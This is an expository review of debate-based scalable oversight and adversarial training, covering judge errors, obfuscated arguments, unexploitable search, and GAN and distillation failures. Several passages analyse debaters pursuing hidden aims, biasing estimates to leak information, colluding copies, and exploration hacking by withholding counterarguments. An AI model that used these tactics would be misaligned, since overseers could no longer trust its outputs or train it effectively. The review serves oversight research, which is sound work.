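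In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposed a protocol for the case where the judge makes few errors but nobody knows where they are. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also replace the judge's answers to some questions with any answers he likes, as long as those questions make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by a distribution μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. If the judge's real errors are also within that limit, they can't do more damage than the errors Bob chooses.

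Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking it about each question separately. Cliff returns to its saved state after each question, so its answers can't depend on earlier ones. The designers can draw questions at random from μ to check that Cliff doesn't overrule the judge too often. A remaining difficulty is that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

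The strength of the guarantee depends largely on the choice of μ. Suppose μ weights a million questions equally and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 10,000 answers. If Alice's argument relies on 50 of the million answers, he can replace all 50. If μ covered only those 50 questions equally and ε were 10%, he could replace five, and Alice would win if her conclusion held despite any five errors.

Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters lead them to. In the prime example, the judge errs on one number in 16, or about 6% of ordinary questions. But Alice and Bob will keep bringing the debate to 15, where the judge is always wrong, so a test on ordinary questions would understate how often the judge errs in debates. The designers can observe which questions trained debaters lead to, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.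 Further training can also change the questions, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer apply.

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that anyone could measure ε, because many of the questions we would want to ask people have no known correct answers to compare theirs with. Wei Dai also worried that the protocol might give Bob too much power. Suppose the human judge is replaced with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, Bob can overrule the oracle on every question related to it, since these are a tiny fraction of questions about all possible programs. Alice then gets no help from the oracle, even though it is never wrong, and can win only if she can prove her claim herself.

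Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers. Comparing these with ordinary answers would give some information about ε if we also knew μ, which is hard to determine. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this is not ideal. This method finds the largest practical error allowance, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate. Expert teams give better evidence, but they can't reveal errors they share with everyone else.

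### Juries and shared mistakes

As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposed having a jury of people oversee each debate. According to Voudouris, juries help when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but they can amplify a bias that the jurors share. Voudouris, Witte and Akata published a paper on the subject, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, in June 2026. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of meeting the standard, and a recursive debate repeatedly breaks a claim into smaller claims.

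Suppose 11 jurors vote independently on a question that each gets right with probability 0.7. The majority is right 92% of the time. But if something in the debate misleads the jurors and lowers that probability to 0.4, the majority is right 25% of the time. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to choose the answer that each juror is more likely to choose, whether or not that answer is right.

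A jury can improve results on ordinary questions and still make it more effective for debaters to steer debates toward questions that jurors usually get wrong. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest. A single juror is right 75% of the time overall, and a majority vote of 11 jurors is right about 90% of the time. If debaters learn to steer every debate to the difficult tenth, a single juror is right 30% of the time and the jury only 8%.

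*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how correlation limits the benefit of voting. If each of *K* judges has error rate *e* and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

*e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

With no correlation, the variance falls in proportion to 1/*K*. With a correlation of 0.5, it never falls below half that of a single judge, however large the panel, and with perfect correlation it doesn't fall at all. The formula covers only how much the errors vary, so a panel with low variance can still be wrong on average.

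AI judges often share mistakes. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the strongest models mostly got the same cases wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported the result in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. But people share biases too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. A jury drawn from the same population would tend to lean the same way.

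### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest debater may be unable to lead the debate to the right final question, even if the judge would answer every final question correctly. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false. The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob would know. Real debaters have limited computing power, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that finding a flawed part of an argument may be much harder than producing the argument.

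Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with a chain of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step fails. If he picks one at random for the judge to check, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. Otherwise the judge sees a correct step, as would happen if the whole argument were sound. If the judge rules for Alice whenever the chosen step holds, she wins 99.9% of the time. If the judge distrusts every long argument, honest debaters can't use one to defend a true conclusion. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Questioning Alice may not help, because she may not know where the flaw is either.

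*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* shows how to avoid the problem for computations that an honest debater can carry out step by step. There, the debater with the correct answer gets the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. But a companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, shows that obfuscated arguments are a problem again when the model is extended in natural ways to recursive debates.

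In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of identifying the false one. Alice can then dispute his estimates, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

In the chain of 1,000 steps, Bob could give each step a probability of 0.999. If the steps fail independently, all of them hold with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bob has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error, and Alice can't easily show that any particular estimate is too low if she doesn't know where the error is.

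But Bob could say the same about a sound chain. Every step would then deserve a probability of 1, but Alice could show only that each estimate was too low by 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this through stability assumptions, which roughly require a true claim to have a supporting argument whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Under these assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. An argument based on the majority of 1,000 separate observations could meet this condition, but a chain in which every step is essential does not.

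*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents another protocol that relies on similar differences in structure. Bob has to understand Alice's argument well enough to sample the smaller claims that could affect the result, but he doesn't have to know which of them are false. Suppose Alice claims that all 1,000 observations support her, and her conclusion depends on the majority. The conclusion can be false only if at least 500 of the observations are wrong. If it is false, picking one at random exposes an error at least half the time, compared with one time in 1,000 for the chain.

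The relevant measure is fractional block sensitivity, which roughly counts how many separate groups of answers could each change the conclusion if they were wrong. It is 1,000 for the chain, where an error in any one step could change the conclusion, and about 2 for the unanimous majority. The paper proves that this measure determines which problems recursive debate can solve efficiently when the protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Protocols that also use information about how the judge reaches those answers might do better.

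It is unknown how often important questions have arguments stable enough for these methods. Buhl and colleagues also leave open whether polynomial-time algorithms can produce the debaters that the prover-estimator protocol needs.

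## What the shared payoff leaves undetermined

Even with a perfect judge and two capable players, the payoff depends on only part of what the players do. AlphaZero gets 1 for a win whether it takes 30 moves or 130, and its opponent gets −1 either way. The two sides are completely opposed about who wins, but the payoff gives neither a reason to prefer a short game to a long one.

This follows from the definition of a constant-sum game. If two of A's strategies earn A the same reward against B, B's reward is also the same under both, so B has no incentive to steer A from one to the other. If A has some other reason to prefer one of them, it can choose that one without losing any reward. In the same way, when the discriminator couldn't tell black animals from white ones, the generator could produce any mix of colours without changing its reward.

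### A task objective and a latent objective

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what a debater could do with this freedom. In its example, two debaters argue about whether a bridge is unsafe. The one arguing that it is unsafe also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not part of the question. Suppose this debater wins 80% of the time whether it presents measurements of the cracks or photographs of untreated rust, so the opponent wins 20% of the time either way. Both kinds of evidence are true and relevant, but the photographs also point to poor maintenance.

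In the model, a debater has a task objective, Φ, and a latent objective, Ψ. Here Φ is the probability of winning, and Ψ is some other effect of the debate that the payoff function doesn't measure. The debater maximises

Φ + λΨ, subject to Φ ≥ γ,

where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective and γ is the lowest acceptable rate of winning. If γ is 0.75, the debater could also use evidence that wins only 76% of the time but makes the point about maintenance more strongly. Training that rewards wins would discourage that sacrifice, but it would have no effect on the choice between the measurements and the photographs.

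The latent objective that Holland and colleagues analyse is disclosure. They measure how many bits of information what the judge sees of the debate reveals about a hypothesis the judge was not asked to assess. They count this information even if the judge doesn't notice it or it does no harm. A bridge inspector, for example, might want to know about the maintenance. Some disclosure happens even without a latent objective. If a program searches a list at random for any one marked entry, and three-quarters of the marked entries are in the second half, its answer will come from the second half 75% of the time. A correct answer therefore reveals something about where the other marked entries are.

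The main result concerns a debate about a long computation. The prover estimates a probability at each step. The cross-examiner makes its own estimates and can challenge any of the prover's that look wrong, and the judge then checks that step. Both players estimate from random samples, so the cross-examiner must tolerate small discrepancies. A prover with a latent objective can bias its estimates within that tolerance.

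Holland and colleagues proved that a small enough bias barely changes the verdict, keeping the prover's chance of winning within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes. The guaranteed disclosure grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the bias, until it levels off at a substantial share of what there is to learn.

The same thing happens with a slightly unfair coin. Suppose a coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time, and we guess which from the majority of tosses. After 100 tosses the guess is right about 58% of the time, and after 10,000 tosses about 98%, although no single toss reveals the bias.

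The biases in the theorem are much smaller than this and must be below about 0.04 percentage points even for the most stable computations it covers. If every step were close to a fair coin toss, a reader would need about a million rounds to guess a hidden yes-or-no fact correctly 80% of the time. Debates in ordinary language have far fewer rounds, but each statement involves many more choices than a single number does, and the theorem doesn't cover those choices.

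Rewarding the prover more for accurate estimates might not remove the bias, because a large gain on the latent objective could outweigh the extra reward. Holland and colleagues instead let the cross-examiner challenge a run of *W* consecutive estimates for leaning in one direction overall. Random errors mostly cancel over a long run while a steady bias adds up, so this check can catch biases roughly √*W* times smaller than the check on single steps can. When the correct answer is yes, an unbiased prover still wins at least 60% of the time, but one with a steady bias above the new limit wins less than 1% of the time.

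With a run of 10,000 steps, the limit on the bias is 100 times lower. Because the amount revealed per round scales with the square of the bias, a prover at the limit then needs 10,000 times as many rounds to reveal the same amount. But the judge has to check every step in a challenged run, which takes some of the effort that debate is supposed to save.

The check doesn't stop steady biases below the limit, and the proof covers only biases that stay in the same direction. The check also doesn't make transcripts confidential or affect a debater's choice between two pieces of true evidence. Holland and colleagues suggest that overseers should assess what a transcript discloses as well as whether the verdict is right. Shorter debates, less precise estimates and restricted access to transcripts might help, but each would need its own analysis.

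### The unexploitable search game

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) proposes using a second zero-sum game to control the choices that the first payoff leaves open. Tasks such as coding and research advice have many good answers, and an AI system with a hidden aim could always pick the ones that serve that aim. For example, the system could give sound advice on which experiments to run while consistently leaving out something the researchers had overlooked.

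In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed this example. He argued that advice mentioning the oversight would be better, so a judge comparing the two answers would prefer it if the judge could recognise the issue. The choice would then affect the payoff, and a debate opponent would have a reason to point out the omission. The authors replied that two harder cases remain. The flaw may be too difficult to explain, or the harm may come from a pattern across many answers, none of which looks bad alone.

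Their remedy is to make the system choose randomly among equally good answers, so that a hidden aim can't determine the choice. Common training methods tend not to produce this randomness. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* examines training that rewards good answers and penalises departures from a reference model. Under common settings, the trained model tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, even when others earn the same reward. Designers can add a bonus for randomness, but a system that writes code could earn it by varying variable names, which wouldn't make the system safer.

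The proposed game has two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels every possible answer either acceptable or "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the classifier.
3. If the classifier accepts her answer, Alice wins.
4. If the classifier labels it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce an acceptable answer that scores about as well on the original task.

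Bob doesn't need to know what is really harmful, and "evil" means only that his classifier rejected the answer. The fourth rule prevents him from winning by rejecting everything.

Suppose exactly four answers get the top score. Bob's best classifiers each accept one of the four and reject everything else, because he can then offer the accepted answer himself. If Alice chooses among the four with equal probability, she wins 25% of the time whichever one he accepts. If she gives her favourite answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, Bob can accept one of the others and cut her chance of winning to 10%. At the only equilibrium, Alice chooses her answer uniformly at random from the four, and Bob chooses which one to accept in the same way.

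The safety of a random choice depends on what share of the possible answers are good. Pfau and Irving therefore assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score, which they call the symmetric-solutions assumption. For instance, a program with a hidden security flaw might have a neighbour that works equally well without the flaw. They conclude that at least half of Alice's answers will be good, but this requires each bad answer to have its own good neighbour. If one sound program had ten flawed variants that scored equally well, the assumption as worded would hold, but a uniform choice among the eleven would be good only one time in eleven.

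Pfau and Irving present a system that gives harmful answers half the time as a weak first goal, for settings where no single failure is catastrophic. Such a system could still be very unlikely to carry out a hidden plan that works only if 20 separate answers all contain the same kind of flaw. If each answer independently has a ½ probability of containing the flaw, the chance that all 20 do is about one in a million.

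The equilibrium proof assumes unlimited computing power, and the paper acknowledges that maximising randomness directly would give the same result. The game's possible advantage is that designers can limit Bob's options. For example, they could have him define each classifier with a short prompt, so that the classifier accepts only answers the prompt makes more likely. Few short prompts distinguish between arbitrary variable names, so Alice would have little reason to randomise them. It is uncertain whether trained models would learn to randomise well enough. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that, in games such as rock-paper-scissors, models with alignment training were easier for a predictable opponent to beat than the base models they came from.

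### When Bob accepts only harmful answers

Greenblatt's main objection was that Bob can use the negation of a classifier as easily as the classifier itself. If a short prompt can pick out harmful answers, another can pick out harmless ones. Suppose Bob has only these two classifiers. If Alice is always harmless, Bob can choose the one that accepts only harmful answers, offer a harmful answer with a similar score, and win. Alice then has to be harmful sometimes to avoid being predictable. This is Matching Pennies, with "harmful" and "harmless" in place of heads and tails, and at equilibrium Alice gives harmful answers half the time. Training could therefore make a harmless model more harmful. Greenblatt saw no way to reduce the rate from about a half to about zero and concluded, "the proposal feels sunk to me".

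The authors replied that they expected nearly all high-scoring answers to be good, so a model that is always harmless would already be close to the ideal random choice. Suppose 98 of 100 top-scoring answers are harmless. If Bob can single out any one of the 100, Alice chooses uniformly and gives a harmful answer 2% of the time. If he can only tell harmful answers from harmless ones, she gives a harmful answer 50% of the time. Greenblatt pointed out that the 2% result relies on randomising over all the answers, which the authors had hoped to avoid by limiting Bob's classifiers.

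In a further reply, the authors argued that most of the classifiers available to Bob would have nothing to do with safety. For example, a classifier might accept only research proposals that draw on a particular paper. Against a harmless Alice, Bob would mostly choose classifiers of this kind that rarely accepted her answers. Against an Alice with a hidden aim, he would choose classifiers that rejected most answers serving that aim. She could then give only limited weight to any one aim and would have trouble pursuing it across many tasks. They also argued that harmful and harmless classifiers are not symmetrical, because an answer that served many harmful aims at once would probably look bad and lose reward.

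This reply defends a weaker claim than "harmful answers will be rare." It distinguishes between covering a wide range of answers, preventing answers from repeatedly serving the same hidden aim, and making all harmful answers unlikely. It treats the first two as plausible. The third would require many classifiers that accept no harmful answers at all, which the reply considers doubtful for hidden flaws in code. On that point it largely agrees with Greenblatt.

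Greenblatt preferred to penalise answers that a person doing the same task would be unlikely to give. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of his ideas, describes this method. It pushes the system towards ordinary human answers, whereas Bob's classifiers can push it in any direction. The authors objected that the method could limit a system to human ability and would need new human demonstrations during training.

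Neither side had experimental results for the game. A proposed experiment was to take a model trained to write vulnerable code, train it on the game, and see whether the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, lists a simple benchmark for the problem among its open questions.

### Two copies with a shared aim

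The two players can be copies of one model, so they may have the same latent objective. If that objective is only for the copy's own side to win, the copies are as opposed as their rewards. But if it is to bring about a particular outcome in the world, they have a reason to cooperate.

In Holland and colleagues' notation, Alice then maximises Φ + λΨ and Bob maximises 1 − Φ + λΨ. The rewards still add up to 1, but the quantities the players maximise add up to 1 + 2λΨ, which both can increase by raising Ψ. If several strategies give a player the same chance of winning, that player prefers the one that best serves the shared aim, however small λ is.

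The two copies may also give up some reward to keep something hidden. Suppose Bob has a 40% chance of winning and finds a counterargument that would raise it to 50% but reveal something both copies want to hide. If a win is worth 1 and keeping the secret is worth 0.15 to each copy, Bob gets 0.55 on average by staying silent and 0.50 by speaking. Alice also prefers silence, which gives her 0.75 instead of 0.50.

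If Bob ever tries the counterargument, he wins more often and training makes him more likely to use it again, so the arrangement can last only if he avoids trying it. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that withhold good counterarguments because they don't want people to know about them. They take no position on how likely models are to develop such aims, but their safety argument requires evidence that the debaters are not giving up substantial reward in this way.

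A shared aim would also weaken the two remedies above. Holland and colleagues' proofs assume an honest cross-examiner, but a copy that shared the prover's aim might not challenge a biased run of estimates even when that would win the debate. Pfau and Irving warn that the players in their game, Alice and Bob, could collude in the same way, although Bob is supposed to make Alice randomise.

Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could. But it would also hardly fall if Bob kept avoiding the same counterarguments. They also suggest drawing many answers from a trusted model and measuring the reward the best one earns. This could reveal a good argument that both copies had avoided, but only if the trusted model was capable enough to find it.

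## Experiments in which a dataset is the standard

A GAN's labels are always correct, but its discriminator can still miss important differences between real and generated samples or rely on irrelevant ones. Researchers have measured both failures in image generators and robots, and more recently in language models.

### What the generator is optimising

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a generator facing the best discriminator minimises the JSD between its output and the data. Many researchers treated this as a description of how training works, which suggested that GANs shouldn't work. Real pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so early in training the generated pictures probably don't overlap with them at all. The JSD is then log 2, however far apart the two sets are. "Wasserstein GAN" illustrates this with two parallel lines, one for the data and one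 for the generator's output. The JSD stays at log 2 until the lines coincide, so its slope is zero and can't guide the generator towards the data.

Fedus and colleagues tested this thought experiment in practice. They placed the training data along a random line in a high-dimensional space and had the generator produce points along a second line, which training could move. The discriminator was a small network that took five training steps for each of the generator's 200,000. With the non-saturating loss, the generator's line moved onto the data even when the two lines started parallel, though the fit was weaker in higher dimensions.

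The JSD corresponds to the best possible discriminator, whose output can jump from 1 on the real line to 0 right beside it. A small network's output changes gradually between the lines, so its slope leads towards the data. The non-saturating loss amplifies that slope when the discriminator is confident. Training the discriminator 100 times per generator step gave worse results than training it 1, 5 or 10 times, which is consistent with this explanation.

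Fedus and colleagues accepted that the JSD describes the equilibrium and disputed only that it describes how training reaches it. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) went further in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*. A divergence should be zero when the discriminator can do no better than output ½, but the usual generator losses keep rewarding the generator for pushing the discriminator's output past ½ towards 1. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested four families of alternative losses, including some that rewarded generated samples for getting the same score as real ones. Most of them worked about as well as the standard losses, whether or not they were divergences, on a synthetic spiral and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

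A generator trained to get the same score as real data still learns from the comparison with real data, even though it isn't trained to make the discriminator as wrong as possible.

Defenders of the divergence view can reply that the generator overshoots and the discriminator then corrects the estimate of the divergence when it retrains. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that this reply fits only GANs that train the discriminator many times between generator steps. The best face generator of the time used one discriminator update per generator step. The divergence view does better at predicting where training ends, as Shannon and colleagues showed in an experiment with two bell curves.

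Designers still take precautions against sets of real and generated images that don't overlap. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey of fast image generation, describes a method that adds the same kind of noise to both before they go to the discriminator.

Other recent work has the discriminator compare images in pairs, as *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) proposed. If a real image gets a raw score of *r* and a generated one gets *g*, the discriminator's estimated probability that the real image is more realistic is 1/(1 + e^(−(r − g))). *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) combined this idea with penalties on the discriminator's slope in R3GAN. Its loss provably converges when training starts close enough to the equilibrium, and it works without many of the tricks that earlier GANs needed.

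Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, trained larger GANs using the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They reported Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images as represented by a pretrained network called Inception. Lower scores are better. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, their best model scored 2.18 after 60 passes through the data, while strong competing models that also generate an image in one step scored 3.43 after four times as many passes.

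Large GANs often have the discriminator assess the same picture at several resolutions. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) found that rewarding realism at each resolution doesn't ensure that the larger versions refine the smaller ones, so it added a separate penalty for inconsistency between versions.

### Too few different images

Arora and colleagues had proved that a generator with a limited stock of images can fool any discriminator of limited size. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether trained GANs produce only a limited stock of images. They used the birthday paradox, which says that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator can make *N* equally likely images, a batch of roughly √*N* will probably contain a repeat. Arora and Zhang used a program to select the 20 most similar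 pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

Researchers trained a standard GAN on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. At least half of the batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate, which suggests that the GAN could generate about 400², or 160,000, different faces, fewer than the training set contained. The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training photograph, so the generator had not simply memorised the data.

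A GAN that also learned to convert images back into the generator's input needed batches of about 1,000 images to produce duplicates, which suggests it could generate about a million different faces. But *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a summary of the theory, describes a later proof that this design can also get a near-perfect score while producing only a small set of images.

When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator and kept the other settings fixed, the number of different faces the generator produced grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This result matches the theorem, though they called the test crude. The designers wanted the full variety of human faces, but the payoff rewarded images that this particular discriminator couldn't distinguish from photographs.

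The count can mislead if some images are much more common than others. Suppose one image makes up 10% of a generator's output and the rest never repeat. A batch of 20 would contain that image at least twice about 61% of the time, even though the generator can make an unlimited number of others. The generator's problem would be that it makes one image too often, not that it can make only a few. The test also works poorly on blurry images, because people can't tell whether two of them show the same thing.

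### Augmentations that leak into the pictures

With a small dataset, the discriminator memorises the training images and its feedback becomes useless. The usual remedy in machine learning is augmentation, adding altered copies of the data, such as rotated or recoloured pictures. But a GAN's generator learns to produce the alterations too. If the designers add noise to the training photographs, the generator makes noisy photographs, because the payoff now rewards them.

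Researchers had earlier tried to avoid this by training the discriminator to give the same output for an image and its altered copy. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) showed that this method can also fail, using small horizontal and vertical shifts as the alterations. The discriminator had learned to ignore shifts, so the generator produced shifted faces without losing any reward. As a result, the average of 10,000 generated faces was much blurrier than the average of the real ones.

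Karras and colleagues altered every image the discriminator saw, whether real or generated. This works if the original distribution can be worked out from the altered one. For example, blanking out a random 90% of the images works because the remaining 10% still show what the originals look like. But rotating every image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° with equal probability fails because the discriminator can no longer tell which way up the originals were.

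Suppose the program applies such a random turn with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.8, 40% of upright photographs stay upright, and 20% end up in each of the other three orientations. If a generator made sideways faces, 40% of its images would have that same sideways orientation after this step, and the discriminator could detect the difference. If *p* is 1, each orientation appears 25% of the time whichever way the generator's faces point.

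The generated images always had the correct orientation when *p* was below about 0.85. When *p* was too high, the generator settled on an orientation at random. The designers wanted upright faces, but sideways ones now earned the same payoff. This happened even before *p* reached 1, because a network that learns from limited samples can miss a small difference in frequencies.

Karras and colleagues therefore had the program adjust *p* during training, raising it when the discriminator became too confident about the training images. With a few thousand images, this often gave results that had previously required ten times as many. With only 2,000 faces, however, the program raised *p* beyond the safe range, and image quality began to decline once *p* passed about 0.5.

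### Irrelevant features in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator learns to distinguish recordings of an expert from recordings of an agent, such as a robot. The agent gets more reward when its behaviour looks more like the expert's. The designers want the agent to do the task, but it is rewarded for anything that makes the two sets of recordings harder to tell apart.

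In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues studied this problem with simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator memorised where the blocks had started in all 100 demonstrations. It could then identify the expert perfectly from those positions, regardless of whether the red block had been lifted.

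An image generator controls every pixel it produces, so it can remove a difference between its images and real ones once the discriminator detects it. The robot couldn't do this because it had no control over where the blocks started. It got low rewards even when it performed well, so it learned little about the task.

Żołna and colleagues confirmed the cause in two ways. The robot learned much better when they started its episodes with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations. They also collected 25 new human demonstrations, which the discriminator classified as the robot's.

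The problem can worsen as the robot improves. At first, the discriminator can identify the robot by its clumsy movements. Once the robot moves like the expert, only irrelevant differences are left. Żołna and colleagues reduced the problem by ending episodes soon after the robot appeared to succeed, but this wasn't enough when there were extra blocks.

The main remedy was to give the discriminator the first 10 frames of each episode as examples, since nothing relevant had happened in them yet. If the discriminator could tell the expert's opening frames from the robot's, training pushed it to stop distinguishing them. The table shows the approximate best reward, out of a maximum of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods ended episodes early.

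| | Red block alone | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the opening-frame rule** | 165 | 30 |
| **With the opening-frame rule** | 155 | 180 |

The remedy depends on the designers finding examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. Choosing these examples adds information about the task that the demonstrations and labels lack. Robot researchers still use similar learned comparisons. *TAD* (2026), for example, uses one to train a robot to imitate another system's recorded movements.

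### Fixed and learning discriminators

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) applies the method to language models. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GAD where the teacher's text is available but its internal probabilities are not. They collected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to about 200,000 prompts. The student answers the same prompts, and a discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.

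The payoff is the average of −log σ(*D*(teacher's answer) − *D*(student's answer)), where *D* is the discriminator's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The discriminator minimises this payoff and the student maximises it. In practice, the student's reward is the score of its own answer, so the two training objectives are not exactly opposed.

Ye and colleagues compared this discriminator with one they trained in advance and then froze. After about 300 steps against the frozen one, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than the teacher's. Against the discriminator that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

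A simple case shows why this can happen. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the discriminator's ideal score for an answer is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of its frequency in the teacher's output divided by its frequency in the student answers used for comparison. Suppose the teacher gives long answers 20% of the time and the student gives them 10% of the time. Long answers then score log 2, or 0.69, and short ones score −0.12. If the discriminator is frozen, the student does best by giving only long answers. If the discriminator keeps learning, long answers lose their advantage when the student gives them 20% of the time. At 50%, long answers would score −0.92 and short ones 0.47.

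Answers still grew somewhat longer even with the learning discriminator. The largest student's answers to the main test prompts averaged 439 tokens, compared with 322 before training and 329 for the teacher. Ye and colleagues chose which saved version to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so these averages may understate the lengthening. With GPT-4o as the grader, this student scored 52.1 and its teacher 51.7, while ordinary training on the teacher's answers gave 50.6.

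Ye and colleagues found that a stronger discriminator didn't help their smallest student, whose score fell from 48.9 to 47.8 when the discriminator was more than twice the student's size.

A discriminator that keeps learning can also forget how to penalise earlier faults. If a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator trains mostly on refusals and may lose its ability to penalise invented facts, which the student could then produce again. To counter this, Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps. The change improved the score in all 24 combinations of two students, three AI graders and four sets of prompts, with average gains of 1 to 2 percentage points. The 24 results are not independent tests, because they share prompts and reference answers.

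In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identified a different problem, in which the discriminator can succeed at its task but leave the student with almost nothing to learn from. The discriminator's task is to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, but the student learns from differences in score among its own answers to the same prompt. They proved that, for a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers get the same score. In one training run, about 8.5% of the groups of answers had nearly identical scores. A penalty for bunched scores reduced this to below 2%.

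Fixed comparisons cause similar trouble with images. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied generators trained directly on distances like FID. Over 25,000 training steps, a distance computed with Inception, the network used for training, improved by 29.4%, while the same kind of distance computed with another network, CLIP, got 8.5% worse. The paper also reports a noise pattern that visibly damaged pictures but improved their FID from 3.31 to 2.56. The training objective rewarded matching the statistics that Inception records, but the designers wanted pictures that look real.

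Gao and colleagues added a second network that keeps learning to increase the distance between real and generated images, while the generator learns to decrease it. This reduced the visible flaws and improved the distances computed with networks that played no part in training. The added network could have made the distance 100 times larger without finding any new difference, just by multiplying all its outputs by 10. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled its outputs using their spread on real images.

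The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and its evaluator can keep adapting to each other and still end up with a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It recommends anchoring the evaluator to outside information, such as human preferences.

### A critic that chooses what to check

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, kept the learning opponent but used an external validator to determine who wins. In their main experiment, a generator writes a short biography and a critic picks one claim that is likely to be false. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

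Training with RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9% when an eight-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and called the validator 439,000 times, compared with 77,000 for RLAC.

Wu and colleagues then changed one part of the game at a time, using a smaller model. The table gives the average number of claims per biography.

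| | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| **Learning critic** | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| **Fixed critic** | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| **Random validator** | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

Against the fixed critic, the generator improved its accuracy partly by making fewer claims. The learning critic led to more correct claims than the fixed one, but also slightly more errors. Which biography is better depends on how much the designers value completeness, and the validator doesn't measure that.

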